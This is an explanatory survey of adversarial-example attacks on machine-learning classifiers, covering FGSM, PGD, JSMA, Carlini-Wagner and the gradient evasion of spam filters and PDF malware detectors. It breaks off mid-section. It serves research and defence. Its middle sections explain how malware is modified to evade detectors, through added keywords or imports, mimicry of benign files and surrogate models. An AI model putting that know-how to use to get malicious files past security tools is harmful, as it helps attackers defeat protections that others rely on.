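# Adversarial examples: the main attack papers of 2013–2018 and how their methods moved from images to graphs

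## What an adversarial example is

An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered slightly to make a machine-learning model get it wrong. In the best-known case, an image classifier labels a photograph of a panda as a gibbon after someone adds a pattern too faint for a viewer to notice. Spam filters, malware detectors and fraud-detection systems have the same weakness, and attackers have a motive to exploit it there.

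*Wild Patterns* (Biggio and Roli, 2017) dates the study of adversarial examples to 2004, when researchers showed that a few well-chosen edits could get a spam email past a simple filter while keeping the message readable. By 2013 a group had used gradients to get files past a malware detector. The term "adversarial example" appeared that year in work on images. Most later research stayed with images, though some researchers applied the ideas to text and graphs.

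### Classifiers, losses and gradients

A classifier is a function that takes a list of numbers (for an image, the brightness of each pixel) and returns one score, called a logit, for each possible class. A final step turns the logits into probabilities, and the class with the highest probability is the model's answer. The model's weights, often millions of them, determine how much each input number affects each logit.

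The loss is a number that measures how wrong the model's answer is. Most classifiers use cross-entropy, the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the correct class. The loss is about 0.01 when that probability is 0.99 and about 4.6 when it is 0.01. Training computes the derivative of the loss with respect to every weight, moves each weight a little in the direction that lowers the loss, and repeats this many times over the training data.

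An attack changes the input and leaves the model's weights fixed. The attacker computes the input gradient, which is the derivative of the loss with respect to each input value, and changes the input in the direction that raises the loss. If the derivative for one pixel is +3, brightening that pixel by 0.01 raises the loss by roughly 0.03. If it is −3, darkening the pixel by 0.01 has the same effect. Xu, Ma and colleagues (2019) point out in *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in Images, Graphs and Text* that backpropagation, the algorithm that computes the derivatives for training, also computes the input derivatives.

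### Kinds of attack

An evasion attack alters the input to a trained model without changing the model itself. For example, an attacker might put strips of tape on a stop sign to confuse a car's sign recogniser. A poisoning attack alters the data on which a model will be trained. An attacker might plant doctored files in a public malware collection, knowing that a security company will train its detector on that collection. NIST, the US standards institute, now uses both terms in its official taxonomy of attacks.

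In a white-box attack, the attacker knows the model's structure and weights, for example from downloading a published model, and can compute the input gradient directly. In a black-box attack, the attacker does not know the weights and can at most query the model, as a customer of an online image-labelling service can. Black-box attackers commonly build a surrogate model, attack that, and try the resulting input on the real target. This works because inputs that fool one model tend to fool others, a property called transferability. Black-box attackers usually still know something about the target. Biggio and Roli observe that someone attacking an image classifier knows that the inputs are pixels and can guess from the task what kind of images the model was trained on.

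A targeted attack is meant to produce one particular wrong answer, while an untargeted attack succeeds with any wrong answer. Yuan, He and colleagues (2017), in *Adversarial Examples*, give the example of face recognition, where an intruder may want to be mistaken for a specific authorised user or may only want to avoid being recognised. With two classes there is no difference, because only one answer is wrong. Biggio and Roli instead reserve "targeted" for attacks on particular victims or samples, whatever the wrong answer.

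The attacker also works under a budget, a cap on the size of the change. Researchers measure this size in four ways, all called norms. Suppose an attacker changes three pixels of an image by 0.1, 0.2 and 0.2, on a brightness scale from 0 to 1.

- The L0 norm counts the altered values: 3.
- The L1 norm adds up the changes: 0.5.
- The L2 norm is the straight-line distance, the square root of 0.01 + 0.04 + 0.04: 0.3.
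- The L-infinity norm is the largest single change: 0.2.

An L-infinity budget of 0.05 lets the attacker change every pixel in the image by up to 0.05. No norm matches human eyesight very well. Tanay and Griffin (2016), in *A Boundary Tilting Perspective on the Phenomenon of Adversarial Examples*, note that L-infinity gives the same size to changing one corner pixel as to changing every pixel by the same amount.

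### The first results on images

Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues introduced the term "adversarial example" in *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (2013). They took an image and a wrong label and looked for the smallest change, measured by the L2 norm, that would make the network output that label while keeping every pixel within its legal range. Because the exact answer is hard to compute, they approximated it with the L-BFGS optimisation algorithm. They minimised a weighted sum of the size of the change and the loss for the wrong label, and adjusted the weighting between the two.

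The search succeeded on every sample they tried, in every network. AlexNet, then a leading image classifier, correctly recognised a set of photographs but classified them as ostriches after changes that are hard to see even side by side. On MNIST, a collection of small images of handwritten digits, an average distortion of about 0.06 per pixel reduced a small network's accuracy to zero. Random noise of size 1, some sixteen times larger, made the digits hardly readable but still left 51% of them correctly classified, so the errors come from the direction of the change rather than its size.

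The odder finding was that adversarial images made for one network also fooled others. Szegedy and colleagues split the MNIST training set into two halves and trained separate networks on them. They made adversarial digits for one network and scaled the distortion up to 0.1. These digits fooled a differently built network trained on the same half 98% of the time, and a network trained on the other half 43% of the time. Random noise of equal size caused errors less than 3% of the time. Before the scaling, the digits fooled the two networks only 26% and 6% of the time, but they would not have carried over at all if they depended on a quirk of one network's training.

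Szegedy and colleagues guessed that the cause might be that adversarial inputs sit in tiny pockets, too rare to turn up in a test set but spread so densely that one lies near every image, much as there is a rational number arbitrarily close to every real number.

### Many small changes that add up

A year later, in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) argued nearly the opposite, that networks are vulnerable because they behave too much like linear functions.

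Suppose a hypothetical linear classifier multiplies each of 1,000 pixels by a weight of either +0.02 or −0.02, adds up the results, and outputs "panda" if the total is above zero. A photograph scores +0.6, and an attacker may shift each pixel by up to 0.05, a twentieth of its range. The attacker darkens every pixel that has a positive weight and brightens every pixel that has a negative one. Each shift lowers the score by 0.02 × 0.05 = 0.001, so all 1,000 lower it by 1.0. The score falls to −0.4, and the classifier no longer outputs "panda".

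If the attacker had chosen the directions at random, most of the shifts would have cancelled out and the score would typically have moved by about 0.03, which is why random noise has so little effect. When every shift pushes the score the same way, an image with n pixels, weights of average size m and a shift of ε per pixel moves the score by ε × m × n. The effect therefore grows with the number of pixels, even though the L-infinity size of the change stays at ε.

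Real networks are not linear, but Goodfellow and colleagues reasoned that designers build them from nearly linear parts because such networks are easier to train. If so, an attack that is perfect against a linear model should work tolerably against a deep one. This gave them the fast gradient sign method (FGSM):

x* = x + ε · sign(∇ₓL(x, y))

Here x is the original input, y its correct label, L the loss and ∇ₓL the gradient of the loss with respect to the input. The sign function reduces each derivative to its direction, +1 or −1, so every pixel moves by ε in the direction that raises the loss. The attack needs only one gradient computation, while the L-BFGS search needs many. In the targeted version, the attacker replaces y with the desired wrong label and subtracts the step instead of adding it.

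This method produced the panda image with ε = 0.007, which is about the smallest difference in brightness that an 8-bit image file can record. On MNIST, with ε = 0.25, a much larger and quite visible change, a linear classifier got 99.9% of the altered digits wrong. A deeper network got 89.4% wrong, with an average confidence of 97.6% in its wrong answers. Training the deeper kind of network on both clean and FGSM images reduced its error on FGSM images to 17.9%.

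That defence turned out to depend on the attacker taking a single step. Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016), in *Adversarial examples in the physical world*, repeated the step many times at a smaller size, in what they called the basic iterative method:

x₀ = x, and then xₜ₊₁ = clip(xₜ + α · sign(∇ₓL(xₜ, y)))

Each round recomputes the gradient at the current image and takes a small step of size α. The clip operation then keeps every pixel within ε of its original value. Kurakin and colleagues set α to 1 on a brightness scale of 0 to 255 and ran slightly more steps than a pixel needs to change by ε. They compared the methods on all 50,000 validation images of ImageNet, a large set of labelled photographs. The single-step method halved the classifier's accuracy even at the smallest ε, but increasing ε had little further effect until it was large enough to ruin the picture. The iterated method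 fooled the classifier more often at small and moderate ε, and with finer changes. A targeted variant, which steered each image towards the class the network rated least likely, caused the network to misclassify most of the images it had previously classified correctly. It did so at fairly small ε and produced mistakes such as a dog labelled as an aeroplane.

*Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (2017) identified the iterated attack as essentially projected gradient descent, a standard optimisation technique, and most later work calls it PGD. Networks trained only against single-step FGSM remain vulnerable to it, and training on multi-step examples protects them better.

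### What the linear explanation covers, and the disputes about it

The linear account explains why one easily computed step is often enough, why noise is harmless, and why simple linear classifiers are vulnerable too, which the pockets account does not. On the linear account, models trained on the same task end up with similar weights, so a perturbation in the same direction works against all of them, which would explain transferability. Goodfellow and colleagues checked this with digits that had fooled a deep network. When a linear classifier also misclassified one of these digits, it chose the same wrong class as the deep network 84.6% of the time.

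Tanay and Griffin disputed this arithmetic. In the example above, going from 1,000 pixels to 10,000 multiplies the attack's effect on the score by ten, but it also multiplies the original score by about ten, so the attacker is no better off. They enlarged MNIST digits from 28 × 28 to 200 × 200 pixels, over fifty times as many, and found that fooling a linear classifier took just as visible a change as before. They also built a set of images on which a linear classifier has no adversarial examples at all. The left half of each image is noise and the right half is either black or white. The classifier learns to ignore the noise, and the only way to change its answer is to repaint the right half, which also changes the true class. Linearity alone is therefore not enough to produce adversarial examples. They proposed instead that real images occupy a thin slice of the space of possible images,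 and that a class boundary can separate them well but still be tilted so far that it lies very close to the slice. They attributed the most extreme tilting to overfitting.

A second line of criticism concerns deep networks. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) tested whether a network is linear between an image and its FGSM version, and found that the path crosses many separate linear pieces, more than a path in a random direction does. This refutes the assumption of linearity if it is taken literally, but a surface made of many flat pieces can still be almost straight if neighbouring pieces have nearly the same slope. *A single gradient step finds adversarial examples on random two-layers neural networks* (Bubeck, Cherapanamjeri and colleagues, 2021) proved this near-linearity for most two-layer networks with random weights, and showed that one small gradient step flips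 the answer. *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* (Daniely and Mehalel, 2026) extended the one-step result to convolutional networks, the type long standard for images. Both theorems concern untrained networks, so they support the linear view but don't settle whether it holds for trained ones.

Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, attributed adversarial examples to the data rather than the model. They took CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, altered each picture slightly so that a network assigned it to a randomly chosen class, and relabelled it with that class. To a person, the new training set looks mislabelled. Yet a fresh network trained on it classified 63.3% of unaltered test images correctly, where guessing would give 10%. The faint patterns added to the pictures must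 therefore carry real information about the classes, which networks use and people do not. This makes overfitting unlikely to be the full explanation for adversarial examples. It also offers a natural explanation for transferability, since different networks learn the same patterns. Ilyas and colleagues did not rule out other causes, and *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (2023) later questioned whether such patterns should count as useful features.

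The newest explanation is based on superposition. Networks appear to represent more features than they have dimensions, so the features overlap and activating one partly activates others. An attacker can change many unrelated features slightly so that the overlaps add up on the one that matters. Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, showed in toy models that networks with more superposition are more vulnerable, and that training against attacks reduces superposition. In a real image classifier they could test only the second claim, and only indirectly. Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, predicted the best attack on small synthetic networks from the overlaps alone, and PGD found nearly the same attack. They describe superposition as a sufficient but not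 necessary cause, and as an addition to the older explanations. Elimadi (2026), in *Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?*, still describes the question as open. The attacks work whatever the answer is, because they need only a gradient to follow toward an error.

### Graphs

A graph is a set of items, called nodes, and the links between them, called edges. *Understanding Convolutions on Graphs* (2021) gives social networks, molecules, citations and transactions as examples. A graph neural network (GNN) classifies a node using its own features and those of its neighbours. To guess the subject of a scientific article, it can combine the words in the article with the words in the articles it cites. Each layer of the network passes information one link further, so a two-layer network also uses the neighbours' neighbours. The standard version is the graph convolutional network (GCN), and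 Xu and colleagues mention financial companies that use it to judge whether a customer is trustworthy. A fraudster could try to deceive such a model by falsifying their own details, their links to other people, or both.

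## Following the gradient past a malware detector

### Good words in spam

A spammer who rewrites a message until it reaches the inbox is making adversarial examples by hand, and researchers studied this case first. In *Adversarial Classification* (2004), Dalvi, Domingos and colleagues treated spam filtering as a game between a spammer and a filter. Their filter was naive Bayes, which gives every word a fixed weight, positive if the word is more common in spam and negative if more common in legitimate mail. The filter adds up the weights in a message and blocks it if the total is too high. In the simplest version of the game, the spammer can only add words, so the best strategy is to add the words with the most negative weights first.

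Dalvi and colleagues tried this on messages from a linguistics mailing list, 481 of which were spam. The filter missed 94 spam messages before the attack and all 481 once the spammer could add up to 20 words to each. A second filter, which calculated in advance how such a spammer would change the messages, missed only 93.

That recovery depends on each side knowing almost everything about the other. Lowd and Meek (2005), in *Adversarial Learning*, called it unrealistic to assume that the spammer knows the filter perfectly. Their spammer can only send test messages to an account behind the filter and see which ones arrive. The spammer starts from a legitimate message that gets through and makes it more like the intended spam, undoing differences one at a time or replacing two with one, as long as the filter still lets the result pass. Lowd and Meek proved that against a linear filter this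 method never changes more than twice the minimum number of words. On filters trained with 500,000 Hotmail messages, it came within 17% of the minimum more than half the time, but it needed thousands of test messages, and often hundreds of thousands.

Guessing also works, but less efficiently. In a companion paper, *Good Word Attacks on Statistical Spam Filters*, Lowd and Meek measured how many added words it took to get half of the blocked spam past a naive Bayes filter. A spammer needed 112 words if they picked ones that are common in Reuters news stories and rare in spam, but 29 if they first sent about 62,000 test messages. Random dictionary words made a message look more like spam, because so many spammers were already padding their messages with them. Lowd and Meek found only one effective remedy, which was to retrain the filter often.

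All these attacks exploit fixed weights. If a word lowers the score by the same amount in every message, the spammer can rank the words once and reuse the list. In a nonlinear classifier, the effect of one feature depends on the others, so no such list exists. In 2013 Šrndić and Laskov, who had built a detector for malicious PDF files, reported that their most aggressive attack got only 0.025% of malicious files past a nonlinear classifier. They attributed this to the nonlinearity. Biggio and Roli recall that this result made them ask what would happen if someone designed the attack for a nonlinear classifier. The gradient offered a way to design one, because it gives the weight of every feature at the attacker's current point.

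### Two papers, one model of the attacker

Two papers from this group are easy to confuse. *Evasion attacks against machine learning at test time* (Biggio, Corona and colleagues, 2013) presented the gradient attack and tried it on PDF malware. *Security Evaluation of Pattern Classifiers under Attack* (Biggio, Fumera and Roli, 2014) set out a general procedure for testing classifiers and did not include a gradient attack or PDFs. "Biggio et al. 2014" usually means the second paper. The 2013 paper cites an early online version of the 2014 paper as the source of its attacker model.

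That model has three parts:

- **Goal.** The attacker may want to get malicious items accepted, to make the system useless for legitimate users, or to extract private information from it. The attack may concern particular items or any items at all.
- **Knowledge.** The attacker may know the training data, the features, the learning algorithm, the trained weights, or the answers the classifier gives to queries, in any combination.
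- **Capability.** The attacker may be able to poison the training data or may be limited to evasion. The model also specifies how many items the attacker controls, which features they can change and by how much.

The tester fills in these details, works out the attacker's best strategy, and simulates the attack at increasing strength. Biggio, Fumera and Roli wanted designers to do this before releasing a system, instead of patching it after real attacks.

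In their spam experiment, they trained eight filters that performed almost equally well on normal mail, then simulated a spammer who added or disguised a growing number of words. With 30 to 50 words changed, depending on the filter, all the test spam got through. One filter, a logistic regression with 20,000 word features, resisted the attack clearly better than the rest, but a designer could not have known this from its accuracy on normal mail.

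A second experiment tested a system that checks both a face and a fingerprint. At a setting that normally admits one impostor in 1,000, an impostor with a perfect copy of a client's fingerprint got in about 70% of the time without faking the face. The third experiment was a poisoning attack on a network intrusion detector, and researchers later adapted this kind of attack to graphs.

### Lowering the score within a budget

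The 2013 paper applies the model to evasion. The classifier computes a score g(x) from a list of features x, and labels the item malicious if the score is zero or more and legitimate if it is negative. The attacker starts from a malicious item x⁰ and solves this problem:

minimise g(x), subject to d(x, x⁰) ≤ d_max

Here d is a distance, such as one of the norms, and d_max is the budget. Szegedy and colleagues, working on images at about the same time, looked for the smallest change that produces an error. Biggio and colleagues instead minimized the score within a fixed budget, because a defender can catch a file that only just crosses the boundary by moving the threshold slightly. Biggio and Roli later argued that this approach is also the better security test, since it measures how many attacks succeed at each budget.

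The algorithm is gradient descent on the input:

1. Compute the gradient of g at the current x and rescale it to length 1.
2. Move x a fixed distance in the opposite direction.
3. If x is now more than d_max away from x⁰, move it back to the edge of the permitted region.
4. Repeat until a step no longer lowers the score noticeably.

This is the same method as PGD, and Biggio and Roli describe the version used on images as an independent rediscovery.

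The attack works on any classifier whose score has a usable derivative. Two of the targets were support vector machines (SVMs), classifiers that place the boundary as far as they can from the nearest training examples. A linear SVM has the score g(x) = w·x + b, so the gradient is the list of weights w wherever x happens to be, as in the spam filters. An SVM with a radial basis function (RBF) kernel compares x with stored training examples instead:

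g(x) = Σᵢ αᵢ yᵢ exp(−γ‖x − xᵢ‖²) + b

Each xᵢ is a training example, yᵢ is +1 if it is malicious and −1 if it is benign, and αᵢ is its learned importance. Malicious examples raise the score of anything near them, and benign examples lower it. This influence fades with distance at a rate set by γ. Moving against the gradient therefore takes x away from nearby malicious examples and towards nearby benign ones. The best direction changes as x moves, so the attacker recomputes the gradient at every step.

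### Keywords come in whole numbers

A PDF file consists of linked objects, and keywords such as /OpenAction or /JavaScript label what the objects contain. The detectors in the 2013 paper count how often each keyword occurs. An attacker can't easily remove an object without corrupting the file, but can easily add more, because the PDF format lets anyone append a new version to a document. So the attacker may only increase the counts, and d_max is the maximum number of keywords they may add.

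In an invented example, a linear detector gives a malicious PDF a score of 1.8. One keyword has a weight of −0.9, another −0.3, and /JavaScript +0.7. Deleting the /JavaScript entry would lower the score, but the exploit needs that entry. Adding the first keyword once lowers the score to 0.9. Adding it again gives exactly 0, which still counts as malicious. The third addition gives −0.9, and the file passes. With a budget of two additions, the attack would have failed.

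Ordinary gradient descent doesn't produce moves like these. It might add 0.4 of one keyword and 0.1 of another, which is impossible in a real file. Biggio and colleagues describe two solutions. The attacker can evaluate the score at every neighbour of x, meaning every item one allowed change away, but that takes a great many evaluations. If the score is differentiable, the attacker can instead compute the gradient once and choose the neighbour whose change best matches the downhill direction. For keyword counts, this means adding one copy of the keyword with the most negative derivative. The move is accepted only if it lowers the score, because a derivative describes very small changes and adding a whole keyword may overshoot the minimum. Text and graphs raise the same difficulty, since letters and links can't be inserted in fractions either.

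### Attacking a copy

Real attackers rarely have the weights of the detector they want to evade. The limited-knowledge version of the attack assumes that they know the detector's features and type of classifier, but not its weights or training data. They collect their own files from a similar source, label them with the detector's outputs if they can query it, and train a surrogate on the labelled files. The attack then minimises the surrogate's score, ĝ(x), instead of g(x).

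The idea of attacking a copy of the classifier predates the 2013 paper. In the repeated version of Dalvi and colleagues' spam game, the spammer trained a new naive Bayes model on the filter's outputs each round and chose words to fool that model. The 2013 paper combined a surrogate with gradients and nonlinear classifiers. Biggio and Roli call it the first experiment to show that adversarial examples transfer, "at least in a gray-box setting". The qualification is fair because the surrogate was the same type of classifier as the target and used the same features. Later attackers trained surrogates by querying targets of unknown type.

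### What happened to the PDF detectors

Biggio and colleagues took 500 malicious PDFs from a public malware collection and 500 benign ones from the web. They made five random splits, each with 500 files for training and 500 for testing, and extracted about 100 keywords per split. They set each detector to raise false alarms on 0.5% of benign files, then measured how many malicious files it missed as the number of keywords the attacker could add rose from 0 to 50.

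The linear SVM missed almost every malicious file after 5 to 10 additions, and changing its training settings made no difference. The attack on it was as simple as the invented example. It added one keyword, usually /Linearized, until its count reached the experiment's cap of 100, then moved to the next. Evading the RBF SVM took more additions, but the pattern was similar.

Attacks through a surrogate did only slightly worse than attacks with full knowledge, even though the surrogate had learned from 100 files, a fifth as many as the target. The attacker also hardly needed to query the target, because surrogates trained on the files' true labels worked about as well as those trained on the target's labels, which were nearly all correct. However, the surrogate's files came from the same collection as the target's training files, and a real attacker might not find such a close match.

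### Why the neural network looked safe

The third type of target, a small neural network with one hidden layer, seemed much more robust than either SVM. Most attacks on it stopped after a few steps without finding a file that passed as benign.

This happens because the network's last step squeezes a raw value h(x) into the range from 0 to 1 with the sigmoid function, g = 1/(1 + e^(−h)). By the chain rule, every component of the gradient then contains the factor g(1 − g). This factor is 0.25 when g is 0.5, but only about 0.001 when g is 0.999. The hidden units contribute similar factors. When the network confidently labels a file malicious, a step in any direction therefore barely changes the score, which meets the algorithm's condition for stopping.

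The plateau says nothing about whether an evasive file exists a few keywords away. Biggio and colleagues showed that many did, by adding a second term to the objective:

minimise ĝ(x) − (λ/n) Σᵢ k((x − xᵢ)/h)

The sum runs over n known benign files xᵢ, and h is now a fixed distance scale rather than the network's raw value. The function k is close to 1 when x is near a benign file and falls to 0 as the distance grows. In the PDF experiment h was 10, so a benign file that differed by 10 keywords contributed about 0.37 and one that differed by 50 contributed less than 0.01. The sum is a kernel density estimate, which measures how densely benign files surround x, and λ sets its weight. The paper calls the sum the mimicry term, after attacks that disguise malicious network traffic as normal traffic. Malware researchers later named the combined method gradient descent with kernel density estimation,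 or GDKDE, as in *Adversarial Deep Ensemble* (2020).

Mimicry still provides a gradient where the classifier's score is flat, so it can move the file to a region where the score falls. It also keeps the attack away from regions with no training data, where a surrogate's score is unreliable. With mimicry, the neural network missed far more malicious files, whether or not the attacker had its weights, and the RBF SVM also did worse. Attacks on the linear SVM became less successful because its gradient already gave the most direct route to evasion, and imitating benign files used up the limited changes the attacker could make.

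In the paper's example with handwritten digits, the attack without mimicry turns a "3" into an image that the classifier labels "7" but that hardly resembles a 7. With mimicry, the image becomes a visible blend of the two digits. Biggio and Roli later described these as the first adversarial digits against nonlinear algorithms, although the 2013 paper states that the target was a linear SVM.

The network had seemed safe because an attack on it failed. Šrndić and Laskov had made the same mistake with their detector, taking a failed attack as a sign of robustness. They later ran the gradient attack on nonlinear PDF detectors and, as Biggio and Roli report, found them vulnerable.

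### From counts back to files

The experiment left out decision trees. Most PDF detectors used them, usually in large ensembles, according to the survey *Towards Adversarial Malware Detection* (2018). Slayer, whose keyword counts Biggio and colleagues borrowed, was one such detector. A tree's score changes in jumps and is flat in between, so it has no useful gradient. The 2013 paper left such classifiers to future work. Attackers have since got round the problem by computing gradients on a differentiable surrogate or by doing without gradients. *Learning to Evade Static PE Machine Learning Malware Models via Reinforcement Learning* (2018) describes a genetic search that used only the detector's score. Starting from 500 malicious PDFs, the search produced nearly 17,000 variants and had a 100% success rate against the two leading PDF detectors it targeted.

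The gradient attack outputs only a list of counts, so the attacker still has to build a working PDF that matches it. This is easy for keywords, since inserting comments raises the /Comment count and adding pages raises /PageLayout. Biggio and colleagues warned that other features, such as counts of short byte sequences, are much harder to turn back into a file. Malware researchers now call this the inverse mapping problem. Biggio and colleagues suggested editing the actual file at every step and choosing the edit that brings its features closest to where the gradient points. *REPLICANT* (2026) describes the usual solution for Android apps, which is to transplant working pieces of code with known effects on the features from benign apps.

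Attacks that only add content still work. *Learning to Look Benign* (2026) trained a generator to add imported system functions to Windows malware without removing any, moving each sample towards the benign category it already most resembled. The detector was an ensemble with no gradient, so the generator was trained against a differentiable copy. Adding 20 imports cut the share of malware the detector caught from 87.5% to 30%.

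The 2013 paper proposed drawing the boundary tightly around the benign files, so that an attacker would have to imitate them closely, which may be impossible for a file that must carry an exploit. It predicted that this would cause more false alarms, and later PDF detectors did have this problem. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025) report in *Analyzing PDFs like Binaries* that one hardened detector flagged 4.96% of benign files, and that retraining on adversarial files had raised the rate to as much as 85% in another case. They attribute these false alarms to the keyword and path features that the detectors inherited. Their own detector represents a PDF as a graph of objects that refer to one another and classifies it with a graph neural network. It withstood every attack they tried while flagging 0.07% of benign files.

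Simple counts and presence lists are still used because they take little computation, even on millions of files. *More Is Never Less* (2026) describes them as state of the art for a first line of defence, and proposes to protect them with a monotone detector, whose score never falls when someone adds content. In the invented example, such a detector could not have any negative weights, so the attacker would gain nothing by adding keywords, but the detector would also lose what those keywords revealed about which files are harmless.

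## Changing only the few features that matter most

FGSM and PGD change almost every pixel by a small amount. An attacker can instead change only a few pixels, each by as much as necessary, which keeps the L0 norm of the change small rather than the L-infinity norm. *The Limitations of Deep Learning in Adversarial Settings* (Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues, 2015) introduced the best-known early attack of this kind, the Jacobian-based saliency map attack (JSMA). It is a targeted white-box attack, but it doesn't require the training data. Papernot and colleagues expected it to be especially useful for inputs such as malware, which are harder to alter than images.

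### The forward derivative

A network that recognises the ten digits has ten outputs, and each of them depends on all 784 pixels of an MNIST image. The forward derivative is the table of all 7,840 derivatives, one for each combination of output and pixel. Mathematicians call such a table a Jacobian:

∇F(x) = [∂Fⱼ(x)/∂xᵢ], for every input i and every output j

The loss gradient in FGSM has only one number per pixel, which combines the effects on all ten outputs. An attacker can tell from it whether brightening a pixel raises the loss, but not which classes gain and which lose. The forward derivative has a separate number for each pixel and output. Papernot and colleagues compute it with the chain rule, layer by layer from the input to the output, whereas backpropagation starts at the output and works backward.

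They illustrated it with a tiny network trained to output 1 if both inputs round to 1, and 0 otherwise. For the inputs 1 and 0.37, the network outputs 0.11, which correctly rounds to 0. Raising the second input to 0.43 should make no difference, because 0.43 also rounds to 0, but the output jumps to 0.95. The derivative of the output with respect to the second input has a sharp peak in this region and is small when either input is near 0. An attacker who computes this derivative therefore knows where a small change will have a large effect.

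### The saliency map

A saliency map gives each pixel a score for its influence on a classifier's answer. Researchers first used such maps to visualise how networks make predictions. In JSMA, the score measures how much brightening pixel i would help to turn the image into the target class t:

- S(x, t)[i] = 0 if ∂Fₜ/∂xᵢ < 0 or Σⱼ≠ₜ ∂Fⱼ/∂xᵢ > 0
- S(x, t)[i] = (∂Fₜ/∂xᵢ) · |Σⱼ≠ₜ ∂Fⱼ/∂xᵢ| otherwise

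The first condition rules out pixels that would lower the target's output. The second rules out pixels that would raise the sum of the other outputs, because the target's output has to exceed them. The product of the two effects ranks the remaining pixels. A second map, with the signs reversed, ranks pixels to darken.

The second condition matters in Papernot and colleagues' experiments because they used the logits, which don't have a fixed total, so one pixel can raise all ten at once. They didn't use probabilities because the final conversion to probabilities produces extreme derivatives. Probabilities add up to 1, so when the target's probability rises, the total for the other classes falls by the same amount. With probabilities, the second condition would therefore be redundant, and the score would be the square of the target's derivative.

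### Two pixels at a time

Very few single pixels meet both conditions. JSMA therefore searches for pairs, and adds up the derivatives of the two pixels before it applies the conditions. Papernot and colleagues give this example:

| | Effect on the target class | Total effect on the other classes | Meets both conditions? |
|---|---|---|---|
| First pixel | 5 | 0.1 | No |
| Second pixel | −0.5 | −6 | No |
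| Both together | 4.5 | −5.9 | Yes |

Changing the first pixel raises the target class's output a lot, but also raises the other classes' output slightly. Changing the second pixel lowers the other classes' output a lot, but also lowers the target's slightly. Changing both raises the target's output and lowers the others', so the pair scores 4.5 × 5.9 = 26.55.

The full attack is a loop:

1. Compute the forward derivative at the current image.
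2. Score every pair of available pixels and choose the best pair.
3. Set both pixels to full brightness and remove them from the search.
4. Repeat until the network outputs the target class, the budget runs out or no pixels are left.

Papernot and colleagues set each chosen pixel to full brightness because the attack altered more pixels when it took smaller steps. A step this large can overshoot, as can adding a whole keyword to a PDF. Unlike the attack by Biggio and colleagues, JSMA doesn't check whether a change has helped, and it never reverses one.

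### Results on handwritten digits

Papernot and colleagues tested the attack on LeNet, an early convolutional network for reading handwritten digits. They took 10,000 images from each of the MNIST training, validation and test sets and tried to turn every image into each of the nine other digits, which made 270,000 attempts. Each attempt could change at most 14.5% of the pixels, enough for 56 rounds of the loop. The attack succeeded 97.10% of the time, and the successful attempts changed 4.02% of the pixels on average, or about 32 out of 784. Each adversarial image took less than a second to make. Darkening pixels worked in only 64.7% of 9,000 attempts. Papernot and colleagues suggest that this is because erasing parts of a digit leaves the network with less information for recognising any class.

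Some digits were harder to turn into others. To measure this, they defined the hardness of going from a source class s to a target class t:

H(s, t) = ∫ ε(s, t, τ) dτ

Here ε is the average share of pixels changed when the attack has a success rate of τ. They ran the attack with nine budgets, from 0.3% to 38.3% of the pixels, and estimated the integral from the results. Hardness is high when the attack has to change many pixels to succeed often. The digits 1 and 7 were hard targets, while 0, 8 and 9 were easy, probably because brightening pixels can only add ink, and a 1 or a 7 contains little.

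Measuring hardness requires thousands of attacks, so Papernot and colleagues also looked for a way to predict it. They defined "adversarial distance" as the share of pixel pairs that score zero before the attack begins. It followed roughly the same pattern as hardness, and they proposed using the smallest distance over many images as a measure of a network's robustness. However, the distance only reflects how many pixel pairs JSMA can choose from at its first step, and a network with few such pairs could still be vulnerable to another attack.

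They also showed digits to 349 people on Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks. The participants correctly identified 95.3% of the original digits and about 90% of those with up to 14.29% of their pixels changed. When more pixels were changed, the figure fell to 71%. Papernot and colleagues concluded that people cannot perceive the changes, but the participants were asked only whether each picture showed a digit and which one. Someone can notice a scatter of white dots and still read a 3, so the study doesn't support that conclusion.

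### Removing pixels instead of adding them

Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, showed that JSMA changes far more pixels than necessary. JSMA starts with no altered pixels and adds two at a time. Their own L0 attack starts with permission to change every pixel and takes this permission away step by step:

1. Search for the smallest change, in the L2 norm, that produces the target class using only the permitted pixels.
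2. Estimate how much each pixel contributes, by multiplying its change by its derivative at the altered image.
3. Return the pixel that contributes least to its original value and keep it there.
4. Repeat until the search fails, then use the last image that worked.

Each new search can readjust all the remaining pixels, and it can set them to any brightness. In JSMA, early choices are final. Carlini and Wagner compared the attacks on 1,000 test images from each dataset, with a randomly chosen target class for each image. Every attack in this comparison succeeded every time, but the average number of altered pixels differed widely:

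| | MNIST | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|
| Carlini and Wagner's L0 attack | 16 | 13 |
| JSMA using logits | 56 | 58 |
| JSMA using probabilities | 45 | 110 |

Carlini and Wagner's average of 56 changed pixels for JSMA on MNIST is well above the 32 that Papernot and colleagues reported. The two papers used different networks, and Carlini and Wagner set no limit on the number of pixels, so their average includes difficult cases that would have counted as failures under the 14.5% limit.

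They also repeated an experiment in which Papernot and colleagues had used JSMA to draw each digit on a blank image. JSMA's 0, 2, 3 and 5 were clearly recognisable, but none of the digits produced by the stronger attack were. This suggests that the network could classify the images without most of what JSMA had drawn.

JSMA's other main limit is the computation needed to search pairs of pixels. An MNIST image has about 307,000 pairs. The ImageNet classifier that Carlini and Wagner attacked takes 299 × 299 pixels with three colour values each, and they estimated that searching all pairs would take 2³⁶, or about 69 billion, operations per step. Searching single pixels instead made the attack much less successful, so they recorded JSMA as failing on every ImageNet picture. The obstacle was the size of the images, although Papernot and colleagues had seen no reason why their method should not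 work on larger networks. Carlini and Wagner's attack always reached a randomly chosen target class on ImageNet and changed 410 pixels on average, less than half a percent of the picture. On small images, it was 2 to 10 times slower than JSMA.

### Later versions

Carlini and Wagner also noticed that JSMA with logits treats all classes other than the target as equally important. Suppose that brightening a pixel raises the target's logit by 10 and the logit of the least likely class by 15. JSMA rejects this pixel, even though the unlikely class has almost no chance of being predicted.

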